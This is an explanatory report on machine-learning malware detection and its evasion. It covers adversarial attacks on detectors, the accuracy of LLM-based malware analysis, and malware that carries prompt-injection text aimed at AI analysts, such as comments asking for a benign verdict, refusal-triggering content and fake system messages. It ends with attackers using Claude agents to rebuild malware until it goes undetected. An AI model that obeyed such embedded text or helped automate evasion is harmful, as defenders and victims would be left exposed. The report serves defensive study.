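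An attacker working on features looks for a change δ that brings the detector's score, h(φ(z) + δ), below the threshold. To use the result, the attacker needs a real program z′ whose features are close to φ(z) + δ, which is difficult because there is usually no formula for turning a list of features back into a program. Software is also harder to alter safely than a photograph, since a slight change to one pixel does little harm but a change to one byte may stop a program from starting. Changing a program to alter one feature also tends to alter others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

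"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" sets out four requirements for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes to an actual file, and the program must still do what it did before. The file should look ordinary to a person who examines it, and the changes should survive clean-up steps such as removing code that never runs. Researchers have to rely on tests to check that a program's behavior hasn't changed, because no general method can prove that two programs behave identically, a limit related to Turing's result on the halting problem.

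Skipping tests of whether modified malware still works can inflate an evasion rate. If a change breaks the malware so that it does no harm, a detector is correct to label it benign. An attack that broke every program this way could therefore score 100% evasion.

Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack to meet their own requirements, using about 170,000 Android apps and a full copy of each detector. The attack evaded two research detectors 100% of the time, excluding apps on which their tools failed, and usually took under two minutes per app. They installed and started the changed apps on a simulated phone but did not test each malicious function. They based their claim that the malware still did harm on the design of the changes.

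One of the two detectors was a hardened version of the other, designed to make attackers change more features. It did, but the extra changes took little effort. Its developers had measured security by the number of features an attacker must change, which overstated how hard the detector was to evade.

### A commercial product

In July 2019, the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber published an attack on CylancePROTECT, an endpoint product whose antivirus component used a neural network. Its researchers had analysed the product's engine and model. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, one method worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384 samples.

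The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notices about software flaws, reported in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the bypass had a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests, compared with roughly 85% in outside reports. The center did not explain the difference, but judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. The method did not change the malware's own code, so the altered programs probably still worked.

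Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July and had automatically sent customers a fix by 21 July. It could act that quickly because the researchers published their findings, whereas an attacker who found the same weakness through private testing would have had every reason to keep it secret. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published method, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to find others. It advised companies not to rely on machine learning alone and to keep using signatures, rules and checks on network traffic and email.

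### The evasion competitions

In annual competitions from 2019 to 2021, many attackers tried to evade the same detectors, and organisers used a sandbox to check that the attackers' files still worked. The first took place weeks after the Cylance disclosure, though its organisers had planned it before then. Under the rules in Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received full copies of three open-source models, including MalConv, and had to get 50 malicious files past them.

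MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that about 70 people registered for the contest and 11 evaded at least one model. Two contestants scored the maximum 150 points. Some changes contestants tried made the malware useless, and traditional signature scanning still caught many of the files that evaded the models.

The organisers warned that none of the three models was fit for real use. They had lowered the thresholds so that each model caught every original file, which made the two neural networks wrongly flag more than half of harmless files. Even with these lower thresholds, contestants got malware past the models.

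Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) opened the next contest to defenders, and two teams submitted working detectors. Contestants were not given copies of these, but a third model was available to everyone. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports that about 60 people registered and five evaded at least one model with malware that still worked. The winners, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, evaded all three models, including the detector they had submitted and the winning defence, which *Against All Odds* (2020) describes as a combination of several different models.

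The contest was designed to avoid the realism problem, but for its last five days a software fault made the system accept files that crashed. The organisers found the fault after they had announced a winner, and the corrected ranking put a different entrant first.

All the contestants together used 5,654 scans, which would have cost about $1.70 at Scan4You's bulk price.

Defenders entered six detectors in the 2021 MLSEC competition, each of which wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless files in a test set. For the first time, no attacker got a perfect score. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports almost 90,000 submissions designed to evade the detectors, and the best detectors missed fewer than 0.2% of them.

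The 0.2% evasion rate reflects some real progress, since these detectors also raised far fewer false alarms than the neural networks of 2019. But the 2019 contestants had full copies of the detectors, so the years aren't directly comparable. The 0.2% is also a share of all attempts, including the clumsy ones. If each detector scanned all 90,000 files, 0.2% would still be 180 files that got through, and a real attacker would release only those. The winning attackers, again Ceschin and Botacin, achieved 196 evasions with 600 scans across the six models. They also won the defenders' contest, and CUJO AI says that knowing their own detector gave them a slight edge as attackers.

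### Do real attackers do any of this?

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues summarized one objection to this research as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they worked with people in industry and could not identify an attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that monitor network traffic for break-ins, and adds that outsiders normally can't see inside those systems or query them.

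The second part of that argument doesn't carry over well to malware. A network monitor sits inside the victim's organisation, while an attacker can often buy an antivirus product and query it at home. The first part is more persuasive, but it applies only to choosing changes with gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* notes that an attacker could run much the same search with random guesses instead, and Anderson and colleagues' random changes had already worked nearly as well as their learned ones. Evidence that an attacker had used gradients would also be hard to find, because malware doesn't usually reveal how its author developed it.

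Elastic made a more practical objection in 2019, that attackers more often change a program's source code or the way they build it than edit the finished file as the contestants did. The crypting trade also suggests that attackers choose whatever is cheap and works. The laboratory studies are good evidence that detectors have blind spots, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals find them the same way.

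### Rewriting by language model

Language models bring the research closer to what attackers do because they can rewrite source code. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (Tran, Dahle and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work so far. The best-known result in that work is an evasion rate of up to 91% against a machine-learning detector.

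The 91% figure comes from *LLMalMorph* (2025), in which researchers had an open-weight model rewrite ten Windows malware programs into 618 variants. It is the highest rate for any one program and kind of rewriting, and the detector was a single classifier, not a full security product. Commercial engines on VirusTotal were harder to evade. Rewriting cut their detection rate by 10% to 15% for three of the more complex programs and by 31% for a simple one. Those engines relied mainly on signatures and static inspection, so the test didn't cover behavioural detection.

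At least 66% of the evasive variants from four of the programs still worked. A researcher had to repair code that failed to compile, though models have improved since and this probably takes less work now. The researchers didn't use the detectors' verdicts to guide further rewriting, so their results cover a single round of changes rather than a testing loop.

Tran and colleagues tested research classifiers for Android malware. One classified 94.7% of ordinary test files correctly. Its accuracy fell to 34% on 100 test files that a small open-weight model had rewritten, and to 48% on 100 rewritten files from its training set.

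These numbers measure how well the classifier named the family a sample belonged to, not how often it detected malware. An app assigned to the wrong malware family might still be blocked. The researchers never compiled or ran the rewritten code, so nobody knows how much of it worked. Rewriting also doesn't account for the whole drop. The same classifier scored only 57.7% on a separate set of unfamiliar malware that nobody had rewritten for the test, so much of its weakness was with new samples in general. Training on rewritten samples recovered up to ten points.

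### What fixed tests hide

Most of these studies measured a detector against one attack or a fixed set of changed files. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how far such results can be trusted, using 12 published defences for language models, not malware detectors. Some defences were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop hidden text in a document or web page from hijacking the model. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

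Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each defence and adjusted them based on the results. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. One failed 96% of the time, although its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a standard test set. Four of the defences were separate filters that check text for signs of attack, a role close to a malware detector's. Three failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a contest, and collectively succeeded in every scenario.

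The developers' original numbers may well have been accurate for the attacks they tried, but those attacks were old, and several defences had been trained on similar ones. A real attacker can examine the defence before choosing an attack, as a malware author does in a testing loop. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test can prove a defence robust, and that testers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

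They deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so their results show that the defences can be broken, not what it would cost a criminal to do so. The 90% rate also can't be assumed to hold for malware detectors, because altered malware still has to run, a constraint that doesn't apply to text aimed at a language model. In a similar case from malware research, *MERLIN* (2022) attacked one commercial antivirus product with two learning methods, and the evasion rate was 30% with the first and 70% with the second. A vendor who had tried only the first method would have concluded that the product stopped most attacks of this kind.

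## How do defenders use language models to inspect code, and how accurate are they?

Unlike the detectors in those studies, which worked from lists of numbers, an LLM analyst works from text. A defender first converts a file, or a record of what the file did when it ran, into a form the model can read. The model then returns a verdict with an explanation that a person can check. Several large security companies now run such systems. They publish few error rates, but two studies from 2026 measured the approach in detail.

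### From file to verdict

Having a model read every instruction in a compiled program is slow and expensive, and a large program may not fit into the model's input, so other software gathers the evidence first. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) built a collector that extracts a Windows or Linux program's headers, the outside functions it imports, its readable strings (such as web addresses and commands) and its publisher's signature, if it has one. The collector can also use a decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into something like source code. It runs some files for 60 seconds in a virtual machine and records what happens.

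The model reads this evidence along with the defender's instructions. Some systems call the model once per file, while others run it as an agent that picks tools, looks at the results and decides what to examine next. Malware authors write some of the strings the model reads, so Choi's instructions tell it to treat them as untrusted data in case they contain text aimed at the analyst.

A person or a rule then acts on the verdict. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) describes an experimental plugin for AI agents that can block files automatically, but only exact copies of files VirusTotal has already flagged. Less certain cases usually go to a human analyst. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (2026), Zeltser advises that an AI agent may plan the work, run the tools and interpret the output, but that the analyst should verify the findings and take responsibility for the conclusions.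 Zeltser also suggests hiding earlier reports on a sample from the agent, because it may reuse their conclusions.

In *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), a researcher at the antivirus company G DATA describes seeing convincing AI-written reports that were full of mistakes, and security researchers who accepted a model's reading of disguised code as fact. This checking matters because an explanation makes a wrong verdict more persuasive, even though it also makes a correct one easier to check.

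### Systems in use

VirusTotal's LLM code analysis tool, Code Insight, began in 2023 with small scripts. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes how it now handles compiled Apple programs. Software picks out the points where the program starts, its main imports, relevant strings and summaries of selected functions. Google's Gemini model reads this in a single call and writes a short report. VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day and wants Code Insight to examine every one, which leaves little time or money for each.

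On 18 October 2025, Quintero and colleagues ran Code Insight on all 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal received for the first time that day. It flagged 164 as malicious. Together, more than 70 antivirus engines flagged 67, but 30 of those were false alarms by Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft then corrected. One program that no antivirus engine flagged that day downloaded a second script and stole data. By 28 October, eleven engines were flagging it.

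The model found malware that the engines had missed, but the test doesn't provide an error rate. Code Insight appears to have cleared 33 of the 67 files that the engines flagged, in which case it flagged at least 130 files on its own. Quintero and colleagues confirmed some of these as malware and described many others as only suspicious, such as adware. They identified one clear mistake, a component of a legitimate tool for programmers, but didn't say how many of the rest were wrong. They also couldn't count malware that both Code Insight and the engines missed.

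In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype that does much more work on each file. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the system identifies the file's type and maps the order in which its parts can run. A language model then analyzes the program function by function, calling decompilers and other tools, and adds each result to a log. A validator checks the final report against the evidence. In one case, the model wrongly reported that a function was meant to resist analysis, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported.

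Microsoft reported the results of two tests as recall, the share of malicious files that a detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. On public collections of Windows drivers, which are programs that let Windows control hardware, recall was 0.83 and precision 0.98, with a false-positive rate of 2%. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify and that were due for review by human experts. Recall fell to 0.26 and precision to 0.89, with a false-positive rate of 4%.

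The figures from the second test are consistent only if slightly more than half of the files were malicious. Project Ire would then have caught about 580 of some 2,200 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless ones. Malware is much rarer among ordinary files, so precision there would be lower than 0.89. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Microsoft's Mike Walker said that the system had sometimes contradicted a human expert and been right, but the article doesn't report how often the expert was right instead. Microsoft planned to use the system in its Defender security products, and its *Project Ire* page still describes this as a future step.

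The makers of newer products publish even less about accuracy. *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes an agent that combines its reading of a file's code with sandbox results and gives analysts a report to act on, but the paper includes no error rates. The security company CrowdStrike reports over 98% accuracy for an AI agent that sorts security alerts. That figure measures how often the agent agreed with CrowdStrike's own human team, and it can't include malware that never triggered an alert.

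VirusTotal has also extended Code Insight to agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that give an AI agent new abilities. It has analysed 35,878 of them, according to its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). A malicious skill may contain almost no code and instead tell the user to download a program, which leaves an antivirus engine little to recognise. Language models can read the instructions, but they may flag too many harmless skills. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a scanner that used a language model caught 85% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 40 of 60 harmless ones. A system that also monitored what the skills did when they ran caught the same share with five false alarms.

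### Trident

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) first asked Gemini 3 Pro to judge whether programs were malicious from reports on their behaviour, 500 on malware and 500 on harmless programs. The model caught 96.2% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. One of these was a properly signed program, flagged for changing the computer's internet proxy settings. In the researchers' first month of data, 2.3% of the harmless programs matched a rule describing that behaviour.

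A model that judges one file at a time has no data on how many harmless programs behave the same way. Saul and colleagues therefore had the model write testable rules for suspicious behaviour. From 4,307 malware samples it wrote 13,998 rules, each describing a behaviour that might appear in a report. The researchers ran the rules on 7,006 harmless programs and discarded any that flagged one of them or didn't work properly. Many of the remaining 8,648 rules were near-duplicates, so the researchers grouped them into about 2,400 clusters.

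If no rule matches a new file, the system labels it benign. If rules from more than six clusters match, it labels the file malicious. If rules from one to six clusters match, the model reads the report and gives a second opinion.

The programs came from BODMAS, a public collection of Windows files from 2019 and 2020. Saul and colleagues obtained sandbox reports from VirusTotal for 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless files, and removed any verdicts the reports contained. They wrote the rules from the first month of data and tested them on the next twelve, because a detector in use faces malware newer than the data it was built from.

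The rules with the language model as a second check reached a recall of 0.936 and a false-positive rate of 0.0024. Neurlux, an earlier neural network that also learned from behaviour reports, had a recall of 0.925 and a false-positive rate of 0.0097. A conventional machine-learning classifier that used only static inspection had the same recall as the rules and a lower false-positive rate, 0.0010. So on average, the language model did no better than that older technology.

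The older classifier became less accurate over time, however. Among malware families it had seen in training, it missed fewer than 5% of samples a month for nine months, then 15% by the twelfth. The rules and second opinion missed 3% to 7% throughout. They also did better than the classifier on new families in 11 of the 12 months, probably because new malware often behaves like old malware even when the file looks different.

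The full Trident system combines the static classifier and the rules by majority vote, and the model votes only when they disagree. This raised recall to 0.964 and cut the false-positive rate to 0.0003, slightly better results than retraining the static classifier every month with newly labelled files. The combination works because the methods miss different files. Malware that crashes or stays inactive in a sandbox produces a nearly empty report, which gives the rules nothing to match, but the static classifier can still examine the file.

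Gemini 3 was trained years after BODMAS came out, so its training data may include some of these samples. To check, Saul and colleagues had a closely related model write new rules from malware that first appeared in 2026. Those rules alone caught 93.9% of 589 other samples from that year, compared with 94.2% on the older data. The researchers had no new harmless programs, so they could not check the false-positive rate in the same way.

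### One malicious file in a thousand

Just over half of the files in the Trident study were malicious. The share is far smaller on an ordinary company network, so more of the alarms there would be false. Suppose a detector scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious. With the rules and second opinion, it catches 936 of them. It also flags 0.24% of the 999,000 harmless files, or about 2,400, so only 28% of its alarms are real.

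In general, if a share p of files is malicious, a detector with recall r and false-positive rate f has a precision of pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). When p is very small, the false-positive rate matters far more than a few points of recall. Applying the formula to the detectors that Saul and colleagues tested gives these results for the same million files:

| Detector | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
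|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 962 | 87,900 | 1% |
| Rules alone | 942 | 16,000 | 6% |
| Rules with the model's second opinion | 936 | 2,400 | 28% |
| Static classifier | 936 | 1,000 | 48% |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 958 | 800 | 55% |
| Full Trident | 964 | 300 | 76% |

The first row is the least precise, since it comes from only 500 harmless files.

Using the rules alone (second row) catches six more malicious files than the method in the third row, but it also raises about 13,600 more false alarms, or more than 2,000 for each extra catch. Someone has to investigate each false alarm, which Quintero and colleagues say can take hours. Even at ten minutes each, the 2,400 false alarms in the third row would take 400 hours. If the product blocks files automatically, every false alarm also stops someone from using a legitimate program.

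These percentages depend on the assumed share of malware. If one file in a hundred were malicious, 80% of the alarms from the rules with a second opinion would be real. Defenders can reach that share by filtering out the obvious files with fast methods and sending only the rest to a slower system. Project Ire's queue of unclassified files worked this way. Trident would need a similar first stage, since running a program in a sandbox can take five minutes or more.

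### Scoring a model's claims

A model writes Trident's rules, but software applies them. In Choi's MARS, the model instead generates claims about each file, and a fixed formula turns them into a verdict. Each claim describes one behaviour and has a category, such as suspicious network use, and a severity from 1 to 5. For each claim, the formula multiplies the category's weight by a severity factor, then adds up the results. A low total means the file is classed as benign, a middling one as suspicious and a high one as malicious.

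This lets defenders see exactly which claims produced a verdict and change the weights later without calling the model again. Choi could recompute verdicts from two models that their provider had since withdrawn.

However, the formula was less accurate than asking the model directly for a verdict. Choi gave six models the same evidence about 1,195 programs, and direct verdicts were more accurate for all six, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The most accurate model was right 99.7% of the time when asked directly and 90.6% with the formula.

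The 99.7% is weak evidence of how the model would do in practice. A simple classifier that saw only the processor type, file size and three other basic properties averaged 93.6% accuracy across malicious and harmless Windows programs. In Choi's collection, 88% of 32-bit Windows programs were malicious, compared with only 14% of 64-bit ones, so a model could do well without understanding what any program did. The Windows set had only 297 harmless files, and direct verdicts wrongly flagged between 1 and 55 of them, depending on the model. One false alarm in 297 is a rate of 0.3%, about ten times Trident's, but a test this small can't reliably distinguish the two rates.

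Models' verdicts also varied from run to run. Choi asked three models for direct verdicts on 59 files, running each model ten times per file. Depending on the model and the type of program, the decision about whether to raise an alert was the same in all ten runs for 70% to 100% of the files. Taking the majority verdict from several runs would probably help, but each extra run adds to the cost. Choi estimated $3 to $6 per thousand direct verdicts, so a single pass over VirusTotal's two million daily files would cost $6,000 to $12,000.

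### Accuracy against an attacker who tests

Trident's recall figures come from malware whose developers could not have tested against it. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often run the testing loop on public scanners, so some of the BODMAS samples may have been tested against antivirus products of 2019 and 2020, but Trident did not exist then. Its recall of 0.964 is therefore the rate before attackers test against it, and the study did not measure how often malware evades Trident after such testing.

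When Choi removed certain telltale details from the stored evidence, recall fell by 10 percentage points for direct verdicts and by 29 for the scoring formula. Choi did not alter the programs themselves or adapt the removals to the verdicts. The result shows that the systems rely on those details, but it does not measure how often a determined attacker would succeed.

Project Ire's second test used files that other automated tools had failed to classify. This is a little closer to the attacker's situation, although nobody had tuned the files to evade Project Ire itself. Its recall was 0.26, compared with 0.83 on the drivers. The two sets contained different kinds of programs, which may explain part of the drop.

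Evasion also makes a detector's alarms less reliable. If attackers' testing halved the recall of the rules and second opinion, the detector would catch 468 malicious files in the million and still flag 2,400 harmless ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be real.

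## How have malware authors tried to mislead AI analysts?

Malware authors partly control what an LLM analyst reads, so they can add text meant for the model as well as disguise the code. Since January 2025, security companies have found such text in simple scripts, software packages and Mac spyware. In the best-known cases, there was no evidence that the text had fooled a defender during a real attack, but tests show that it sometimes could.

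### Why words in a file can mislead a model

A language model receives the defender's question and the contents of the suspect file as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks where one ends and the other begins. *GuardBreaker* (2026), from the Slovak security company ESET, calls this an architectural weakness of today's models. The model may follow instructions in the file or accept false statements about what the program does. Researchers call this prompt injection, and they call it indirect when the text reaches the model through a file or web page instead of coming from the user.

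A signature scanner doesn't have this weakness, because text in the file can't change the scanner's rules. A defender can tell a language model to distrust whatever the file contains, as Choi did in MARS, but that warning is also text, in the same input as the file's contents.

Fetterman, who works at Cisco's threat research group, Talos, distinguishes this technique from older ways of hindering analysis. Encrypting a program or checking for analysis tools interferes with software that takes programs apart. Text aimed at an AI analyst takes effect one step later, when a defender's software extracts words from the file and passes them to a model.

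The text also usually does nothing when the program runs. The computer ignores comments, which are notes written in a script, so attackers can add one with almost no effort and without breaking the malware.

### FRUITSHELL and Skynet

The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers were using it. A two-line comment at the top was meant to make any AI model that read the file wrongly judge it harmless. It is unknown whether the comment ever worked for a real attacker.

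Other authors copied the comment anyway. Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four unrelated actors. None of these scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL, and some were considerably more advanced.

The copying is weak evidence that the comment works. An author who repeatedly tested it against language models would probably have changed the wording along the way. Nine identical copies look more like the work of people who added the comment because it was easy to add and might help.

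Skynet was the first case to get public attention, although FRUITSHELL is older. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded Skynet to VirusTotal in early June 2025, and Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described it later that month. The program looked unfinished. It set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Like FRUITSHELL, it contained text meant to trick AI analysts into judging it harmless.

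Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and went on analysing the program. The test was small, and Check Point claimed only that the attack failed against some models. Both models had been available since April, so Skynet's author could have tried them and found that the attack failed on them. The author may have tested against a weaker model, or not tested at all. Check Point guessed that the motive was practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement.

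A Check Point consultant told The Stack that Skynet was much less sophisticated than a state-backed group's malware. Check Point still expected more attempts, because the arrival of sandboxes had led to hundreds of techniques for evading them and its researchers thought AI analysts would have the same effect.

### Attempts to stop the analysis

By June 2026, some malware authors were trying to stop the model from finishing its analysis instead of persuading it that the file was harmless. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a group of Python packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download from public collections. Attackers had added text on subjects that models refuse to discuss, so that an AI scanner would decline to continue. Some were legitimate packages that the attackers had tampered with.

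The same broad campaign also used other approaches, including a text that ESET says was meant to get a clean verdict. In a separate incident, attackers padded a package with so much filler that a model might reach its context limit before it got to the malicious part.

*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an analysis by the security company Socket, which thought the refusal text could work against weak systems that feed the start of a file to a model without isolating it as untrusted. Socket also stressed that the text did not affect signatures, rules about behaviour or other conventional methods.

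SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from SentinelOne's research team, describes a more elaborate attempt to mislead AI analysts, found in a program that steals browser data and saved passwords and lets an attacker run commands on the victim's Mac. Someone uploaded the program to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and the researchers noticed it when Apple updated the malware scanner built into Macs. SentinelLABS is highly confident that it belongs to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea.

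The program contains 38 fake system messages. SentinelLABS concluded that they were meant to make an AI agent doubt that its session was working properly, so that it would abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis. Earlier cases had used a single block of text. These messages also imitated the format in which an analysis tool might present data to its model, which suggests the author had thought about how such tools work. SentinelLABS did not report testing the messages on a model, so their effect is unknown.

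GuardBreaker became known at the end of August 2026 and was much simpler. ESET found it in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloaded and installed a program that the group uses to deliver more malware. The script's author had added a comment containing a request that models are trained to decline. ESET believes the comment was meant to make a model refuse before it reached the malicious code.

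UAC-0099 usually targets the transport and energy sectors. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, adds that it has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. ESET took the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. That is plausible, since the group has also checked victims' computers for well-known analysis tools. But adding a comment takes so little effort that the group may have been guessing.

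There is no public evidence that GuardBreaker made any model refuse, and it didn't stop people from investigating. Ukraine's computer emergency response team described the attack's malware chain in July, weeks before ESET drew attention to the comment.

### The Talos study

Talos has published the broadest measurements so far. It found its samples with CAIRN, a toolkit that searches information about files, such as the strings they contain and records of what they did in a sandbox, without downloading or running the files. CAIRN has up to 24 search filters, one of which looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). Rules and clustering then help researchers sort the results into families.

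*Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) examines 84 malware samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026, from four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. It reports that malware authors at every level of sophistication try to mislead AI analysts, including those behind MANTLEMAZE, which also tries to disable endpoint security products from the operating system's kernel. The techniques ranged from plain comments to text tailored to particular language models, and the best ones steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

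The 35% is for the best techniques, and the others did worse. A model is rarely the only thing that examines a file, so 35% isn't the share of malware that would escape detection. It is still high enough to matter to a defender who relies heavily on one model's answer.

Running the model several times and taking the majority verdict helps only modestly. If each run independently had a 35% chance of reaching the verdict the attacker wanted, the majority would still be wrong 28% of the time with three runs and 24% with five. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the same model reads the same misleading text every time, so the runs aren't independent.

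The 35% figure isn't an upper limit either. Talos measured techniques that malware authors were already using, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that authors would do better if they adapted their text to the defender's model. Many authors don't seem to do this, since FRUITSHELL's comment has been copied repeatedly. But some have tailored text to particular models, which suggests that they at least consider which model a defender is likely to use.

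So far the technique is rare. Talos's 84 samples span 19 months, and they are far fewer than the files VirusTotal receives in a single day. The true number is probably higher, because a search finds only the kinds of text it looks for.

### Readable text can give malware away

Talos's most useful finding for defenders is that text meant to mislead an AI analyst has to be readable. Attackers can hide malicious code by encrypting it, but text can't mislead a model that never sees it, so defenders can search for the text itself. Copying makes this easier, because one rule that recognises FRUITSHELL's comment would also catch the nine other scripts that contain it.

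Text aimed at an LLM analyst has some chance of misleading it, but also gives every other detector a new clue. A message to an AI analyst makes an otherwise unremarkable script more suspicious. Cadieux advises security teams to flag commands addressed to analysis systems, and to treat any text extracted from a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

Searching for such text has two limits. First, readable text isn't always recognisable as an attempt to mislead. A filter for commands can miss a false statement that describes the program without addressing anyone, so defenders also have to check claims against other evidence. Second, harmless files can also contain instructions for AI systems. The agent skills that VirusTotal scans consist largely of such instructions, so a rule that flagged them all would be useless. A workable rule has to pick out text that tries to influence the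 verdict on the file that contains it.

### What a misled analyst costs the defender

A false benign verdict does the most damage when nothing else will check the file. In a queue of hard cases like the one Microsoft gave Project Ire, a wrong "benign" could be the final verdict unless a person reviews the file. The same mistake may make no difference in a product that also uses signatures and behavioural detection, because another detector can still block the file.

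Juraj Janosik, who heads artificial intelligence at ESET, told Markovic that some of these other layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells layered products, so it has an interest in this argument, but Socket's observation that conventional methods still work supports it. The other layers can also fail. On 23 June 2026, a month after macOS.Gaslight was uploaded, no static engine on VirusTotal detected it. Apple's rule did, but only by matching that exact file, so it would have missed a version with one byte changed.

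How much a refusal helps an attacker depends on how the defender's software handles a missing verdict. If the software treats "no verdict" as "nothing found", a refusal is as good as a benign verdict. If it sends the file to a person, the attacker gains only time, and the refusal may draw attention to the file.

Even a delay can help the attacker. Cisco Talos warned in an August 2026 newsletter that refusals can slow or halt an investigation run by AI agents, and that the attacker may succeed before a person steps in. Attackers don't always have to plant anything to benefit. When Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work, higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. Defenders therefore have to plan for refusals and can't assume that each one is a sign of tampering.

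*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung et al., 2026) found that misleading context made Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro call 30 of 35 malicious files benign, while direct commands changed none of its verdicts. Prompting the model to distrust the file only about halved the failures. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a file benign, but they rated some merely suspicious and were less confident in many of the verdicts they kept. Newer models have come out since, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use in June 2025, so the results may apply more to older models than to current ones.

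Lower confidence from a detector matters because security teams can't examine every alarm, so they start with the most serious. Suppose a team receives 50 files marked malicious and 400 marked suspicious each day, and has time for 100. It will examine all 50 malicious files and, if it picks the rest at random, one in eight of the suspicious ones. Text that gets a file marked suspicious instead of malicious cuts its chance of a same-day review from 100% to 12.5%, even though the detector still raised an alarm. A defender who counts only malicious files marked benign would not record this as a failure.

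## Have attackers automated the loop?

At least one group has automated the loop, according to Anthropic, whose models the group used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including that of a Russian espionage group it calls GTG-20006. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, changed and rebuilt any program that a product caught, and repeated this until the program was no longer detected.

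### GTG-20006

Anthropic describes one operator as a Russian speaker whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. It considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), Microsoft tracks the same activity as Storm-2945 and treats it as a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. The two attributions aren't fully independent, since Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation.

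The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and companies in the military drone industry. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to send malware to guests.

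The group's agents worked on the malware before and after release. The group designed them to keep changing a tool until security products missed it, and only then put it on the servers victims would download it from. If a product later flagged the tool on a victim's network, the group used Claude to work out which part had been flagged, change that part and reinstall the tool. Scan4You's customers had been able to automate only the checking.

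People chose the targets, reviewed the results, and otherwise mainly stepped in to revise the agents' written instructions. Some routine jobs, such as renewing stolen access to accounts, ran on a schedule with nobody involved. The group did all this without Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, on which the company found no malicious cyber activity.

Anthropic doesn't name any security product the agents tested against or give a success rate for the rebuilding, so the agents may have been getting past a leading endpoint product or only a basic scanner. The group's thefts don't settle the question, because it got in mainly by tricking people into approving sign-ins to their email accounts, which needs no malware. It stole mail from at least eight organisations this way.

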